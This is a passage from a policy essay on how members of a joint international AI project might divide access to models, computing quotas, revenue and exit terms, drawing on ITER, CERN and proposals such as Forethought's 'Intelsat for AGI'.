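The ITER column applies to inventions that a member or its contractor makes. If a Korean company invents a new way to wind magnets for ITER, Indian public laboratories can use it for free in fusion research. An Indian company that wants to build a commercial fusion plant can demand a licence on terms no worse than the Korean company gives anyone else. But it has no such right if it wants to make magnets for hospital scanners, which could be the more profitable use of the invention for many years.

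Licences continue after a member withdraws. This protects what a member has already paid for, but it also means that members lose less by leaving. Members must keep records of the licences they grant and let the other members see those records.

Europe pays much more than ITER's other members for the same access to knowledge, and it accepts this partly because it gets more of the other benefits. Under the treaty, votes on ITER's council reflect contributions, and the distribution of staff posts does too, to some extent. Europe also hosts the site. The state that pays the most for a joint AI project is likely to ask for similar compensation, and members can give it jobs or contracts without withholding knowledge from anyone.

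Equal access to knowledge also makes new members more welcome than they would be at a crowded facility. If an eighth member joined ITER and paid the same as each of the six smaller ones, Europe's share would drop from 45.5 to 41.7 per cent. Each existing member would pay about 8 per cent less and have access to the same knowledge. They would have reason to object only if they saw the newcomer as a rival.

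### Who gains from equal access

Equal access removes the complaint that one partner has seen something the others have not, but it doesn't equalise what members gain. For example, if an invention cuts manufacturing costs by 2 per cent, and member A's industry spends 500 a year on manufacturing, B's 100 and C's 20, free access saves A 10 a year, B 2 and C 0.4. The ratios between the members don't change, but A moves 9.6 further ahead of C. C would object to the invention under Grieco's formula if C's sensitivity to the gap exceeded about 0.04.

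Withholding the invention from A would close the gap by reducing A's gain by 10, without making C any better off. C would do better to ask for something that raises its own gain, such as places for its engineers in the project's laboratories.

There is little direct evidence on who has profited from shared results. CERN warns outside users of its open data that they will lack the tacit knowledge the collaborations have built up over decades, and suggests that the collaborations offer association programmes to make up for this. The warning supports the idea that the same data are worth more to people with experience, but it doesn't show that rich members gain more than poor ones, because it only compares insiders with outsiders. Britain's large share of ESRF's papers doesn't show who profited either, since publication counts don't measure income.

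The facilities already hold some of the records that a proper study would need. ILL informs lead scientists of the people who have downloaded their team's data, and ITER's licence records show which companies use an invention. A joint project could publish such figures by country every year. If C's companies had taken no licences in five years, its government would know that free access was benefiting them little.

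The licences in ITER's treaty cover know-how only if someone has written it down, and a company can charge other members for the trade secrets it brought to the project. ITER's members reduce this problem by dividing the construction work as well as the results, since engineers learn things from building a magnet that aren't in the patent. Members make nine tenths of their contributions in finished components, systems and buildings, and ITER expects this to prepare industry in each member for the next reactor.

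A similar concern applies to proposals for a European AI laboratory. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose a budget of 30 to 35 billion euros over three years and a structure for sharing benefits among the participating governments and businesses. They also want private companies to build on the laboratory's public research. Countries that already have strong AI companies would probably gain most from that, so the others would have good reason to ask for training and research posts.

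### Rights over a trained model

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes models that people can use only through the developer's service from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fully open-source models also come with their training data and code. A joint project can choose something in between by granting members separate rights:

| Right | What the member can do | What the project still controls |
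|---|---|---|
| Query the model | send requests to the project's machines | speed, volume, safety filters and the power to cut the member off |
| Adapt it | train a version on its own data, on the project's machines | the same, and it can inspect the adapted version |
| Run it nationally | use a copy of the weights on its own machines | very little after it hands over the copy |
| Train others on its outputs | use the model's answers to teach another model | only what the contract forbids |

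A right to query a trained model is easy to grant and supervise, but it leaves the member dependent on whoever operates the machines. The member may also have to send confidential records, such as its citizens' medical files, to a data centre abroad.

The right to adapt a trained model matters most to members whose needs the joint programme overlooks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A joint project that serves large members first may never cover such a language, but with that right the country concerned could adapt the model itself.

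Running a copy nationally gives a member the most independence, because it can keep its data at home and continue working if relations with its partners break down. A small model may not even need a data centre. In another of Mozilla's examples, farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to identify diseased cassava leaves without any signal. But the project can't take the weights back once a member has them, and a thief needs to steal only one country's copy. A copy of a very large model is also of little use to a member that has no chips to run it on. Joint custody, in which founders each hold an encrypted part of the weights, is a separate security question.

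The right to train on outputs affects whether members stay, because a member that uses the joint model's answers to build its own model can do better alone than it could before. Its partners may see this as fair use of something it paid for, or as help for a future competitor. A ban is hard to enforce because ordinary work and training can produce similar requests. Members could instead follow ITER and allow this use free for public research, and for commercial purposes on published terms that are the same for every member.

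A small member with few chips should normally prioritise a guaranteed quota of queries over a copy of the weights. A member with a large data centre and an uneasy relationship with the host should prioritise getting the weights.

### Why equal rights need quotas

Every answer takes computing time, so members with the same right to query a model can still receive very different amounts of use. Suppose the project's machines can run 10,000 AI agents at once, but member A wants 9,000, B wants 3,000 and C wants 600. If the operator serves requests as they arrive, members will receive capacity roughly in proportion to what they ask for. The table compares this with two quota systems in which unused capacity goes to members that still need it.

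| | Wanted | As requests arrive | Equal quota | Quota by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 7,143 | 6,400 | 6,635 |
| B | 3,000 | 2,381 | 3,000 | 2,765 |
| C | 600 | 476 | 600 | 600 |

Without a quota, A's heavy use delays everybody, and each member can get more by sending more requests. Under the equal quota, each member may run 3,333 agents. B and C need fewer than that, so both get all they want and A gets the remaining 6,400. Quotas based on contributions of 60, 25 and 15 per cent are slightly better for A and worse for B. Either quota covers C's needs.

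The quota should measure computing time, because requests can require very different amounts of work. Many models have settings for how much they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a "high" setting and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at "max". A host could give every member the same number of requests but keep the highest setting for itself. Members should have the right to choose any setting within their quota. The same safety filters should apply to comparable users in every country.

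### Delay as a smaller share

A member that gets the same model later than its partners has received less, even if the agreement describes their rights as equal. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in stages. On 28 October 2026, the model took first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking while only selected users could run it. *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026) describes these users as people who defend computer systems against attack. Developers, companies, scientists and consumers got access on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

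Thirteen days is a short wait compared with the usual wait for experimental data. But by 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led another index from the same firm. If Carbon lost its lead by then, the selected users had exclusive access to it for at least 13 of the 36 days it led.

Longer delays can make membership almost worthless, because free models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A public closed model had reached 337 on 1 September, 93 days earlier. A member that received every public closed model more than 93 days late would therefore have been using a model that scored lower than Kimi, which anyone could download.

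The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The lag also depends on which open-weight models a government is willing to use. Kimi is Chinese, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A member that refused to use Chinese models and got access 93 days late would still have been 84 days ahead of Ergo.

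Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla finds about 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, intentionally or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on new tasks.

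Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A joint project's best model might likewise be ahead of anything on sale. The remaining lead of a late member over free models is

L = P + G − D

P is the project's lead over public closed models, G is the lag of free models behind those public models, and D is the member's delay. With a delay of three months, the member's lead in months is:

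| Lag of free models | Project level with public models | Project six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 6 |
| 4 months | 1 | 7 |
| 9 months | 6 | 12 |

In every case the member is three months behind the partners that had access first. When its lead over free models is zero, it has paid for a model no better than one it could have downloaded for free. An ESRF-style three-year embargo would be far worse, since it would last twelve times as long as the lag in the first row.

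The calculation depends on free models continuing to appear. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A ban would make late access more valuable compared with the free alternatives, but it would also leave the late member with nothing to use while it waited.

The simplest rule is to start every member's access on the same day. If the project must first test with a small group, the agreement can include users from every member in that group. If the agreement does allow a head start, it should set a fixed end date and keep the head start much shorter than the current lag of free models, using a published estimate that members agree on in advance.

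### Limiting dangerous capabilities

Some developers delay access to models that find weaknesses in software, because such models could help attackers as well as defenders, and defenders need time to repair what they find. Supporters of restricted access also argue that every extra user or copy creates another opportunity for theft. They would give the full model to a few members with strong security and a limited version to the rest.

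The weakness of this approach is that free models soon acquire similar skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. This is a good reason to give defenders a head start of weeks to act on what they learn, but a poor reason to exclude a member permanently, because attackers won't wait for the project to change its rules.

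The EU's experience with Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, shows how outsiders see access restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic halted access to Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) described the European reaction as a "wake-up call". *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the shutdown to a US export order. Some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept access to a preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

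By 27 June, Anthropic had permission to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported 75 days later, on 10 September, that the EU had access. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the negotiations took five months in total. There was reason for caution, since the model's hacking abilities had raised concerns and only a limited number of users had it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait while American organisations used the model, even though its job is to defend against hacking.

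The EU had not paid for Mythos 5 and had no right to it. A member that had paid for a joint model would have a much stronger complaint. Critics therefore argue that restricting access brings back the fear of falling behind that led states to join.

The two sides disagree about whether the risk of a leak outweighs the risk that a member with sole access to the full model will exploit its lead. Suppose each member that holds the model has a 2 per cent chance a year of letting it leak, and a leak would cause every member a loss of 100. If A, B and C all hold it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 5.9 per cent. If only A holds it, the chance is 2 per cent, so the restriction reduces each member's expected loss by 3.9 a year. But if C thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that A will use its lead to inflict a loss of 60, C's expected loss from the restriction is 6, and it should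 reject it. If C puts that chance at one in fifty, the expected loss is 1.2 and C should accept. A four-week restriction reduces the expected loss from leaks by only about 0.3, so C should accept it only if the chance that A exploits such a short lead is below about one in 200.

Better security could make the restriction unnecessary. If all three members reduced their own chance of a leak to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1.5 per cent, lower than the chance with A alone at its original standard. Members could therefore set the same security requirements for everyone, help members with weaker security to meet them, and grant full access to each member that passes an independent inspection.

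On cyber use, supporters of restricted access would let a few trusted agencies search for weaknesses with the full model and pass the results to the other members, who would get the repairs without the means to attack. Critics would reply that the trusted agencies could keep the most useful weaknesses for their own spies. The critics would give every member's cyber defence agency the same model on the same day and restrict users by their work instead of their nationality, so banks in A and C would wait equally long for repairs.

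Military use is harder because members may be potential opponents. Supporters of restricted access would reserve it for members that have promised to defend one another, or leave it to separate national programmes. Critics would want either a ban for all members or equal access for all their armed forces. Equal access may worry members more than a ban would, since A's larger forces could make more use of the same model. National programmes would also favour A if it can apply what it learned in the joint project and C can't.

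Either side would need to decide who can impose a restriction. At ITER, the council must agree unanimously before proposing international export controls on the project's equipment or technology, so any member can block the proposal. In an emergency, members of an AI project may need a faster process. The project's director could suspend a capability for everyone for two weeks, unless the members voted to extend the suspension. The host government should also promise not to use its own export laws to cut off a member, though a later government could break that promise.

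A ban on military use also conflicts with a member's right to run the model on its own computers. Inspectors can check the records of the project's machines for forbidden work, but they can check a member's own computers only if that member lets them in. Members who want a ban they can verify may have to keep the model on the joint machines and accept depending on the state that hosts those machines.

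## Dividing revenue and adding up the whole bargain

If every member of a joint AI project gets the same access to the model, the leader gives up an advantage, but giving the leader a larger share of the revenue can make up for it. This works only if there is enough revenue and if money can buy what a member lacks.

### Forethought's plan for the equity

The most concrete proposal is the "Intelsat for AGI" that Forethought published in January 2026. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. They would divide the equity, meaning ownership of the project, as follows:

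| Holder | Equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | invests in proportion to its equity |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | invest in proportion to their equity |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | half divided equally per country, half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | for sale in stages; only countries get votes |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't train very large models without permission and doesn't attack members. Profit is shared according to investment. The plan doesn't say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 per cent, but if they split it equally, each would have about 1.9 per cent and New Zealand would owe as much as Germany. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost 1 trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and each of the eight would have to contribute nearly 21 billion dollars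 to a run of that size.

That figure is higher than 1.9 per cent of a trillion because someone has to pay for the 10 per cent that countries in good standing seem to receive free. If the other holders pay for it, the United States supplies 57.8 per cent of the capital (52 out of 90) but receives 52 per cent of the profit, and every investor in effect gives up a tenth of its return.

Forethought defends the American majority as feasible, because the United States already leads in AI and the most likely alternative to a joint project is one that it controls alone. Selling equity in stages would pay for successively larger training runs. The free tenth would give outsiders a reason not to steal the model or race against the project. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. Its main concerns are that such an arrangement would be very unusual,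 could make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and could concentrate too much power.

### Objections to the plan

The United States could pass any ordinary decision even if every other member voted against it. Major decisions, such as when to release a model's weights, need two thirds of the votes. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, so they could overrule everybody else if they agreed. This gives China little reason to join and stop its own training runs.

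The two-thirds rule would also let the United States start with a two-thirds majority of its own if votes are counted on issued equity alone. Until someone buys the 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity has an owner, and the United States holds 67.5 per cent of that. It would keep its majority if companies bought nearly all of the 23 per cent, since they get no votes. Forethought's summary of the plan prevents the United States from deciding alone by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders, so it would need five of the other eight. The draft treaty in the same document omits this requirement, and a drafter who copies the treaty should put it back.

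*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues against international projects in general because they take a long time to negotiate, they may be too slow to compete, and a staff drawn from many countries is hard to protect from spies. It proposes instead that governments, funds and individuals around the world be allowed to buy shares in one or more AI companies, under property laws that courts already know how to apply. This arrangement could start much sooner, but buying shares gives a government no computing time and no right to use the model, so it divides only the revenue and some of the votes.

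Another objection is that a tenth is too little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technology, whether or not they helped to create it. By that standard, offering equity for sale isn't enough, because a poor country that can't afford it gets no material benefit. The free tenth does provide one, but it is small. Suppose the project makes a profit of 100 billion dollars a year and 190 countries with 8 billion people are in good standing. They share 10 billion dollars, an average of 1.25 dollars per person. Because half of that money is divided equally among countries, a state with 1 million people gets about 27 dollars per person and one with 1.4 billion gets 64 cents.

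Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer no detailed plan, but they expect that free services and openly released models will be needed as well as action by states. Other research supports treating money as one benefit among several. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI governance has no systematic way to bring these benefits to the countries where most of the world's people live.

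States also have a selfish reason to share. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, sharing AI resources could persuade countries behind the frontier to sign. Under one proposal it covers, states that met international standards would also restrict trade in AI products with those that did not. Forethought's plan uses both methods too. But a country that joins for $1.25 per person is probably responding to the threat of losing trade, and may leave when it finds another supplier.

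### Tiered membership in Europe

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory with no dominant state. Its founders would be the EU's members and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and get votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive research and to products that run on the laboratory's own machines.

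| | Forethought | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest holder | United States, 52% | not fixed |
| Votes | by equity | partly by investment |
| Companies | may buy equity without votes | may fund programmes in return for part of the intellectual property |
| Revenue | profit by investment, with a tenth for countries in good standing | reinvested at first; method of sharing left open |
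| Countries outside the core | dividend and limited access to models | partial membership for a smaller fee |

Tiers let a project admit more countries without giving all of them its most dangerous models. They also create a new grievance, because partial members can see exactly what they are missing. A government should therefore be able to qualify for the upper tier by its own efforts, such as by meeting a security standard and paying a published fee. If existing members can vote to reject a qualified applicant, it may remain in the lower tier permanently.

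The laboratory would publish its early models openly. When models became too risky to publish, it would license the weights to trusted companies in return for funding, and it would run the most dangerous models only on its own machines. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that this last stage could bring in more than the programmes cost. Dividing revenue would therefore become a serious issue just as access became most restricted, so members should settle the formula while revenue is still small.

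In an earlier paper, Juijn and colleagues suggested a shareholder system that favours smaller countries while still encouraging larger ones to invest more. They gave no formula, but a simple one would divide a fifth of the revenue equally and the rest in proportion to the capital each member paid. If revenue were 50 and three members had paid 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the capital, the largest contributor would receive 27.3 and the smallest 9.3, compared with 30 and 7.5 if all the revenue were divided by capital.

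### What counts as revenue

The members need to agree on how much is left to divide before they choose a formula. AI chips last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, whose plan spends about 25 billion euros on data centres. If all of that went on chips, the laboratory would have to save 6.25 billion a year to replace them. It would then lose 1.25 billion in a year with 8 billion in sales and 3 billion in running costs, even though it would appear to have made a profit of 5 billion. Intelsat avoided this mistake by repaying capital before it paid its members a return.

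Revenue can also leave the project before any formula divides it. Forethought's draft treaty allows the project to transfer the right to sell its models, and a private company could receive that right. If an American company bought it for 10 billion dollars a year and earned 60 billion from it, the other members would share only the 10 billion. The treaty makes such a transfer a major decision. It should also require competitive bids and a payment that rises with the company's sales.

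### Four rules for dividing revenue

The simplest rule is to divide revenue among members in proportion to the capital each contributed, which rewards them for risking their money. This rule does not account for anything else the members exchange, including any access that the largest investor gave up.

Dividing by use suits income that came from the members' own charges, as it did at Intelsat. It works less well for income from outside customers. Suppose the project earns 50 from outsiders and divides it in proportion to the charges members pay, which are 70 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C. If C pays 1 more in charges, it receives 0.45 more of that income, while A would receive only 0.15 more for the same payment. C therefore has an incentive to run jobs worth little more than half their price.

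An equal split of the surplus gives every member the same gain, so a member that adds very little gets as much as one that the project couldn't do without.

The Shapley value corrects for this by paying each member the average of what it adds. In the earlier example, A, B and C could obtain 60, 10 and 5 alone, 90 (A and B), 75 (A and C) or 20 (B and C) in pairs, and 110 together. The calculation has three steps:

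1. List every order in which the members could join. Three members have six possible orders.
2. For each order, record how much the total rises when each member joins.
3. Average each member's figures.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 35 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 35 | 5 |
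| C, B, A | 90 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 75 | 22.5 | 12.5 |

In the first row, A starts with 60, B raises the total to 90 and C raises it to 110. On average, A gains 15 over its going-alone value, B gains 12.5 and C gains 7.5.

These figures can be checked by looking at each pair of members. A and B create a surplus of 20 by working together, A and C create 10, and B and C create 5. These add up to the whole surplus of 35, so in this example cooperation among all three adds nothing beyond what the pairs create. The Shapley value then splits each pair's surplus in half, so A gets 10 from its work with B and 5 from its work with C. Officials who find the averages hard to explain to a parliament could describe the result this way.

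The Shapley value also gives members less reason to exaggerate what they could obtain alone. If the other figures stay the same, an exaggerated claim raises a member's payment half as much as it would under the equal split.

The disadvantage is that this method needs many estimates, one for every possible group of members. Three members need seven, and Forethought's nine founders would need 511, including guesses about what New Zealand, Japan and the Netherlands could build without the other six. In practice, members would probably group states that contribute similar things and calculate the value for three or four groups. C may also object to the result because it gains half as much as A. By Grieco's formula, it would refuse if its sensitivity to the gap exceeded 1.

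### Combining revenue, computing time and the model

Members receive revenue as well as computing time and use of the model, so dividing each of these by a fair rule can still leave members with unfair totals. Suppose the 110 consists of 30 from computing time for the members' own projects, 30 from using the joint model and 50 from outside customers.

The members divide computing time by contribution, which gives A 18, B 7.5 and C 4.5. They agree on equal quotas for the model, which are worth 12 to A, 10 to B and 8 to C. A's quota is worth more because A has more companies that can use the model. If the quotas had also followed contributions, A would have received 18 from them, so it gives up 6 by accepting equal ones. Before any revenue, the computing time and quotas together give A 30, B 17.5 and C 12.5.

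The next table divides the 50 by each rule. Under the equal split and the Shapley value, the members first work out what each should have in total, then use revenue to make up the difference. The numbers in brackets are each member's total gain over its going-alone value.

| Rule | Revenue for A | Revenue for B | Revenue for C | First refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By capital | 30 (0) | 12.5 (+20) | 7.5 (+15) | A, at any sensitivity |
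| By use | 35 (+5) | 10 (+17.5) | 5 (+12.5) | A, at 0.40 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 41.7 (+11.7) | 4.2 (+11.7) | 4.2 (+11.7) | none |
| Shapley value | 45 (+15) | 5 (+12.5) | 0 (+7.5) | C, at 1.0 |

Dividing revenue by capital gives A no gain from joining, even though the rule looks neutral. A paid 60 per cent of the costs but needs 83 per cent of the revenue to gain as much as the others. The formula suggested above for the Centre's shareholder system would leave A 2.7 worse off than if it had stayed out. A project can combine equal access with generous dividends for small members only if no member could do very well alone.

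The split that treats members equally will look very bad in the newspapers, because C gets only 4.2 out of 50. Members should publish a single account that adds up the value of hours, model access and money. Otherwise each government will quote the item on which it does worst.

A also takes a risk by accepting money in place of access, because revenue can fall while the quotas stay the same. A fixed 83 per cent share for A is fair when revenue is 50. If revenue drops to 25, the share is unfair to A, which ends up 9.2 below its going-alone value while B and C each still gain 9.6. If revenue rises to 100, the share is unfair to B and C, which gain 15.8 each while A gains 53.3.

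A better clause gives A the first 37.5 of revenue each year and divides the rest equally. A needs that 37.5 to reach a gain of 7.5, which B and C each already have from computing time and the model.

| Revenue | Gains with fixed percentages (A, B, C) | Gains when A takes the first 37.5 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −9.2, +9.6, +9.6 | −5, +7.5, +7.5 |
| 50 | +11.7 each | +11.7 each |
| 100 | +53.3, +15.8, +15.8 | +28.3 each |

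This keeps the gains equal whenever revenue is above 37.5, as long as the other values don't change. A might object to receiving only a third of a very large profit after supplying most of the capital. The members could agree to divide revenue above a higher threshold, such as 200, in proportion to investment. Forethought notes that very large benefits should make agreement easier, because even a small fraction would be worth an enormous amount, but that may not persuade a member that fears its partner.

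### When members can trade, and when money is no use

Trading helps when members value the same thing differently. Suppose C lacks the staff to use a third of its computing time. Those hours are worth 0.3 to C and 1.5 to A. If A buys them for 0.9, both gain 0.6, and the gap between them doesn't change. Once C has trained more people, it could also trade some of its dividend for more hours.

If A buys hours from everyone every year, though, its partners never build the skills to use their own hours. The agreement could let members sell hours for a year at a time, but never the underlying right, and could limit how much any member can buy. In the example, a limit of a tenth above its own allocation would let A go from 18 to 19.8. C should also be able to see what A does with the extra hours, or at least whether the work is military.

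Money can compensate a member for what it didn't get only if the member can buy a substitute in time. A hospital service that gets too few queries can use its dividend to rent a commercial model, but a defence ministry that is two years behind its neighbour can't buy back the lost time. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members have the right to buy the most advanced chips, while countries that are only in good standing get a share of the profit without that right. Such a country could receive a large payment and still be unable to buy what it needs most.

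An industrial lead is similar. If A's companies use the model to design better machine tools and C's manufacturers close, a payment to C's treasury supports the unemployed but doesn't bring back the engineers, suppliers or customers. C would do better to ask for part of the project's work to be done on its territory.

A payment can equal the expected loss from a military risk, but it does not reduce the risk, and perhaps no sum would compensate C for losing its independence. Members should therefore agree to limit military use or share control of the machines before they discuss money.

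### Revising the shares

Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI. Whoever appoints the committee would therefore have some control over when the five years begin, and a member that benefits from the interim terms would want the five years to begin late.

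Five years is also a long time to wait after such an event. Intelsat's members could accept early American control in exchange for later talks partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI grows. For the same reason, America's partners should be less willing to postpone the hard questions.

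Reviews should therefore begin before AGI and depend on events as well as dates. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that members agree in advance on thresholds that would change how the laboratory is governed, and what would happen at each. Members could review shares every two years, and again whenever a model passes an agreed test, one member's territory holds more than half of the machines, or revenue triples within a year. They can recalculate use every year by formula, as Intelsat did.

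Setting a price for new members is harder than setting a date. Suppose each percentage point of equity cost 1 billion dollars at the start, and after three successful years an independent appraiser values it at 4 billion. A newcomer that buys five points at the original price pays 5 billion for something worth 20 billion, and the existing holders lose the difference. At the full price, poorer countries can't join. The members could charge the original price plus a return for the risk the founders took. At 15 per cent a year, a point would cost about 1.5 billion after three years. They could also let a poorer country pay out of its future dividends.

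A cap on the largest share of votes needs to be calculated carefully. If votes followed capital in the example, A would have 60 and decide everything. With a cap of 49 and the excess divided equally, B has 30.5 and C has 20.5. Any two members can then outvote the third, so A has no more power than C despite paying four times as much. With a cap of exactly 50, A can block any proposal but needs one partner to pass one. A leader is far more likely to accept this cap, and it still prevents A from imposing decisions on B and C alone.

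Capping votes doesn't require capping profit. The company described in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* could issue shares that earn the same profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. The paper also suggests that the company might limit any single foreign country to, for example, 20 per cent of the shares. A joint project could use similar share classes to let a member invest more without gaining control, which would help if only one member had the money for the next training run.

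### Leaving the project

CERN's members must pay for at least seven years before they may withdraw, as Petropoulos and colleagues note. In an AI project, seven years would cover almost two generations of chips. That is a reasonable minimum, because if a member leaves sooner, the others have to replace its money just as the equipment wears out.

The payment on exit depends on what the members count as the project's property. Suppose C has put in 7 billion dollars, of which 5 billion went on data centre equipment. If the equipment loses value evenly over four years, C's share of it is worth 2.5 billion after two. The trained model might be worth far more than all the equipment, or almost nothing if a better one has just come out. If the payment includes the model at its current value, members have an incentive to leave straight after a breakthrough. If it leaves the model out, C loses its share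 of something it helped to create.

One solution is to pay for the equipment in instalments and let C keep its share of income from models that the project trained while C was a member. This income shrinks as newer models replace the old ones, so nobody has to predict what the old models will be worth. C would also keep the right to use those models, much as licences at ITER continue after a member withdraws, but it would get no models trained after it left.

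Expulsion needs different terms. Petropoulos and colleagues propose suspending a member's votes first, then restricting its access to sensitive technology, and expelling it only for serious breaches such as passing on technology without permission. An expelled member could reasonably lose its access at once, but it should still be paid for its equipment, minus any damages that an independent tribunal awards. Otherwise the remaining members could find fault with a partner in order to take its share.

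A project may also fail as a whole. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage asks how members could gracefully wind down a joint effort that became an ineffective bureaucracy, but leaves open both that question and how to share commercial income. At a minimum, the agreement should specify who receives the machines, who may keep copies of the weights and who remains responsible for protecting them.

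### If the host ignores the formula

All of these terms assume that the member hosting the machines will obey them. Forethought leaves open whether members could enforce any commitment against a partner that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. Once the centre is running, the value a host could get by going alone includes what it could keep by breaking the agreement.

Suppose A hosts the centre and receives 71.7 a year under the equal split. If it seized the centre, it would receive 100 in the first year. Its partners would then stop supplying equipment and staff, and A would fall back to 60 a year. It would gain 28.3 once and lose 11.7 in every later year, so A gains by breaking the agreement only if it expects the agreement would otherwise end within about two and a half years after the first. If A expects it to last longer, an ordinary formula such as the equal split can hold.

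But if AI became capable enough for A to keep the 100 permanently, A would demand at least 100 to stay. B and C could obtain 20 by working without A. Together the members would want at least 120, but the project yields only 110. No division of the revenue could satisfy them all, so any answer to the objection has to reduce what A could keep.

Forethought's safeguards aim to reduce what A could keep if it broke the agreement. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two thirds of the founders. If these measures cut what A could keep from 100 to 65, A would do better to honour the agreement.

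The reliability of these safeguards is doubtful. A host guards the site and could disconnect a switch before it took effect. A switch that any one leader could use would also let a small member threaten the whole project. A milder version would let each founder disable only the chips it owns. Splitting the weights protects a stored model, but a model has to be unlocked to run. When Brundage wrote, the chip features that protect a model during use were not yet practical for the largest models.

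The host's partners could also withhold chips and the machines that make them. The United States relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips and on the Taiwanese company TSMC for the chips themselves. Chips last about four years, so if a host seized the centre and lost both suppliers, the centre would wear out. This threat is weaker because Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, in the hope of attracting China, and because a shortage of chips takes years to have much effect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that a leading project becomes more powerful the less it depends on outsiders. If the host could use AI to build its own chip industry, the threat would disappear. The paper also allows that competitors might soon catch up, in which case a host would gain much less from cheating.

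*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* relies more on law and self-interest. The host would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Wealthy and influential people in the host country would own shares, so they would lose money if the government broke its word. As a last resort, other states could seize the data centres on their territory. These protections are probably strong enough against a government that wants more revenue. They are less convincing in a security crisis, when the paper accepts that the host might restrict what it sells abroad.

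Members can also limit their exposure by joining in stages. Brundage suggests that one participant commit 1 per cent of its computing power, another match it, and the first then raise its commitment to 3 per cent. Commitments could take effect only once enough others had made them. Joining in stages lets members test a host while a betrayal would still do little harm, although a host that plans to cheat has every reason to comply until the last stage. B and C should therefore take part of their return early and in forms that A can't take back, such as trained engineers, copies of older models and machines in their own territory. They would then lose less if A broke the agreement and would have something to build on afterwards.
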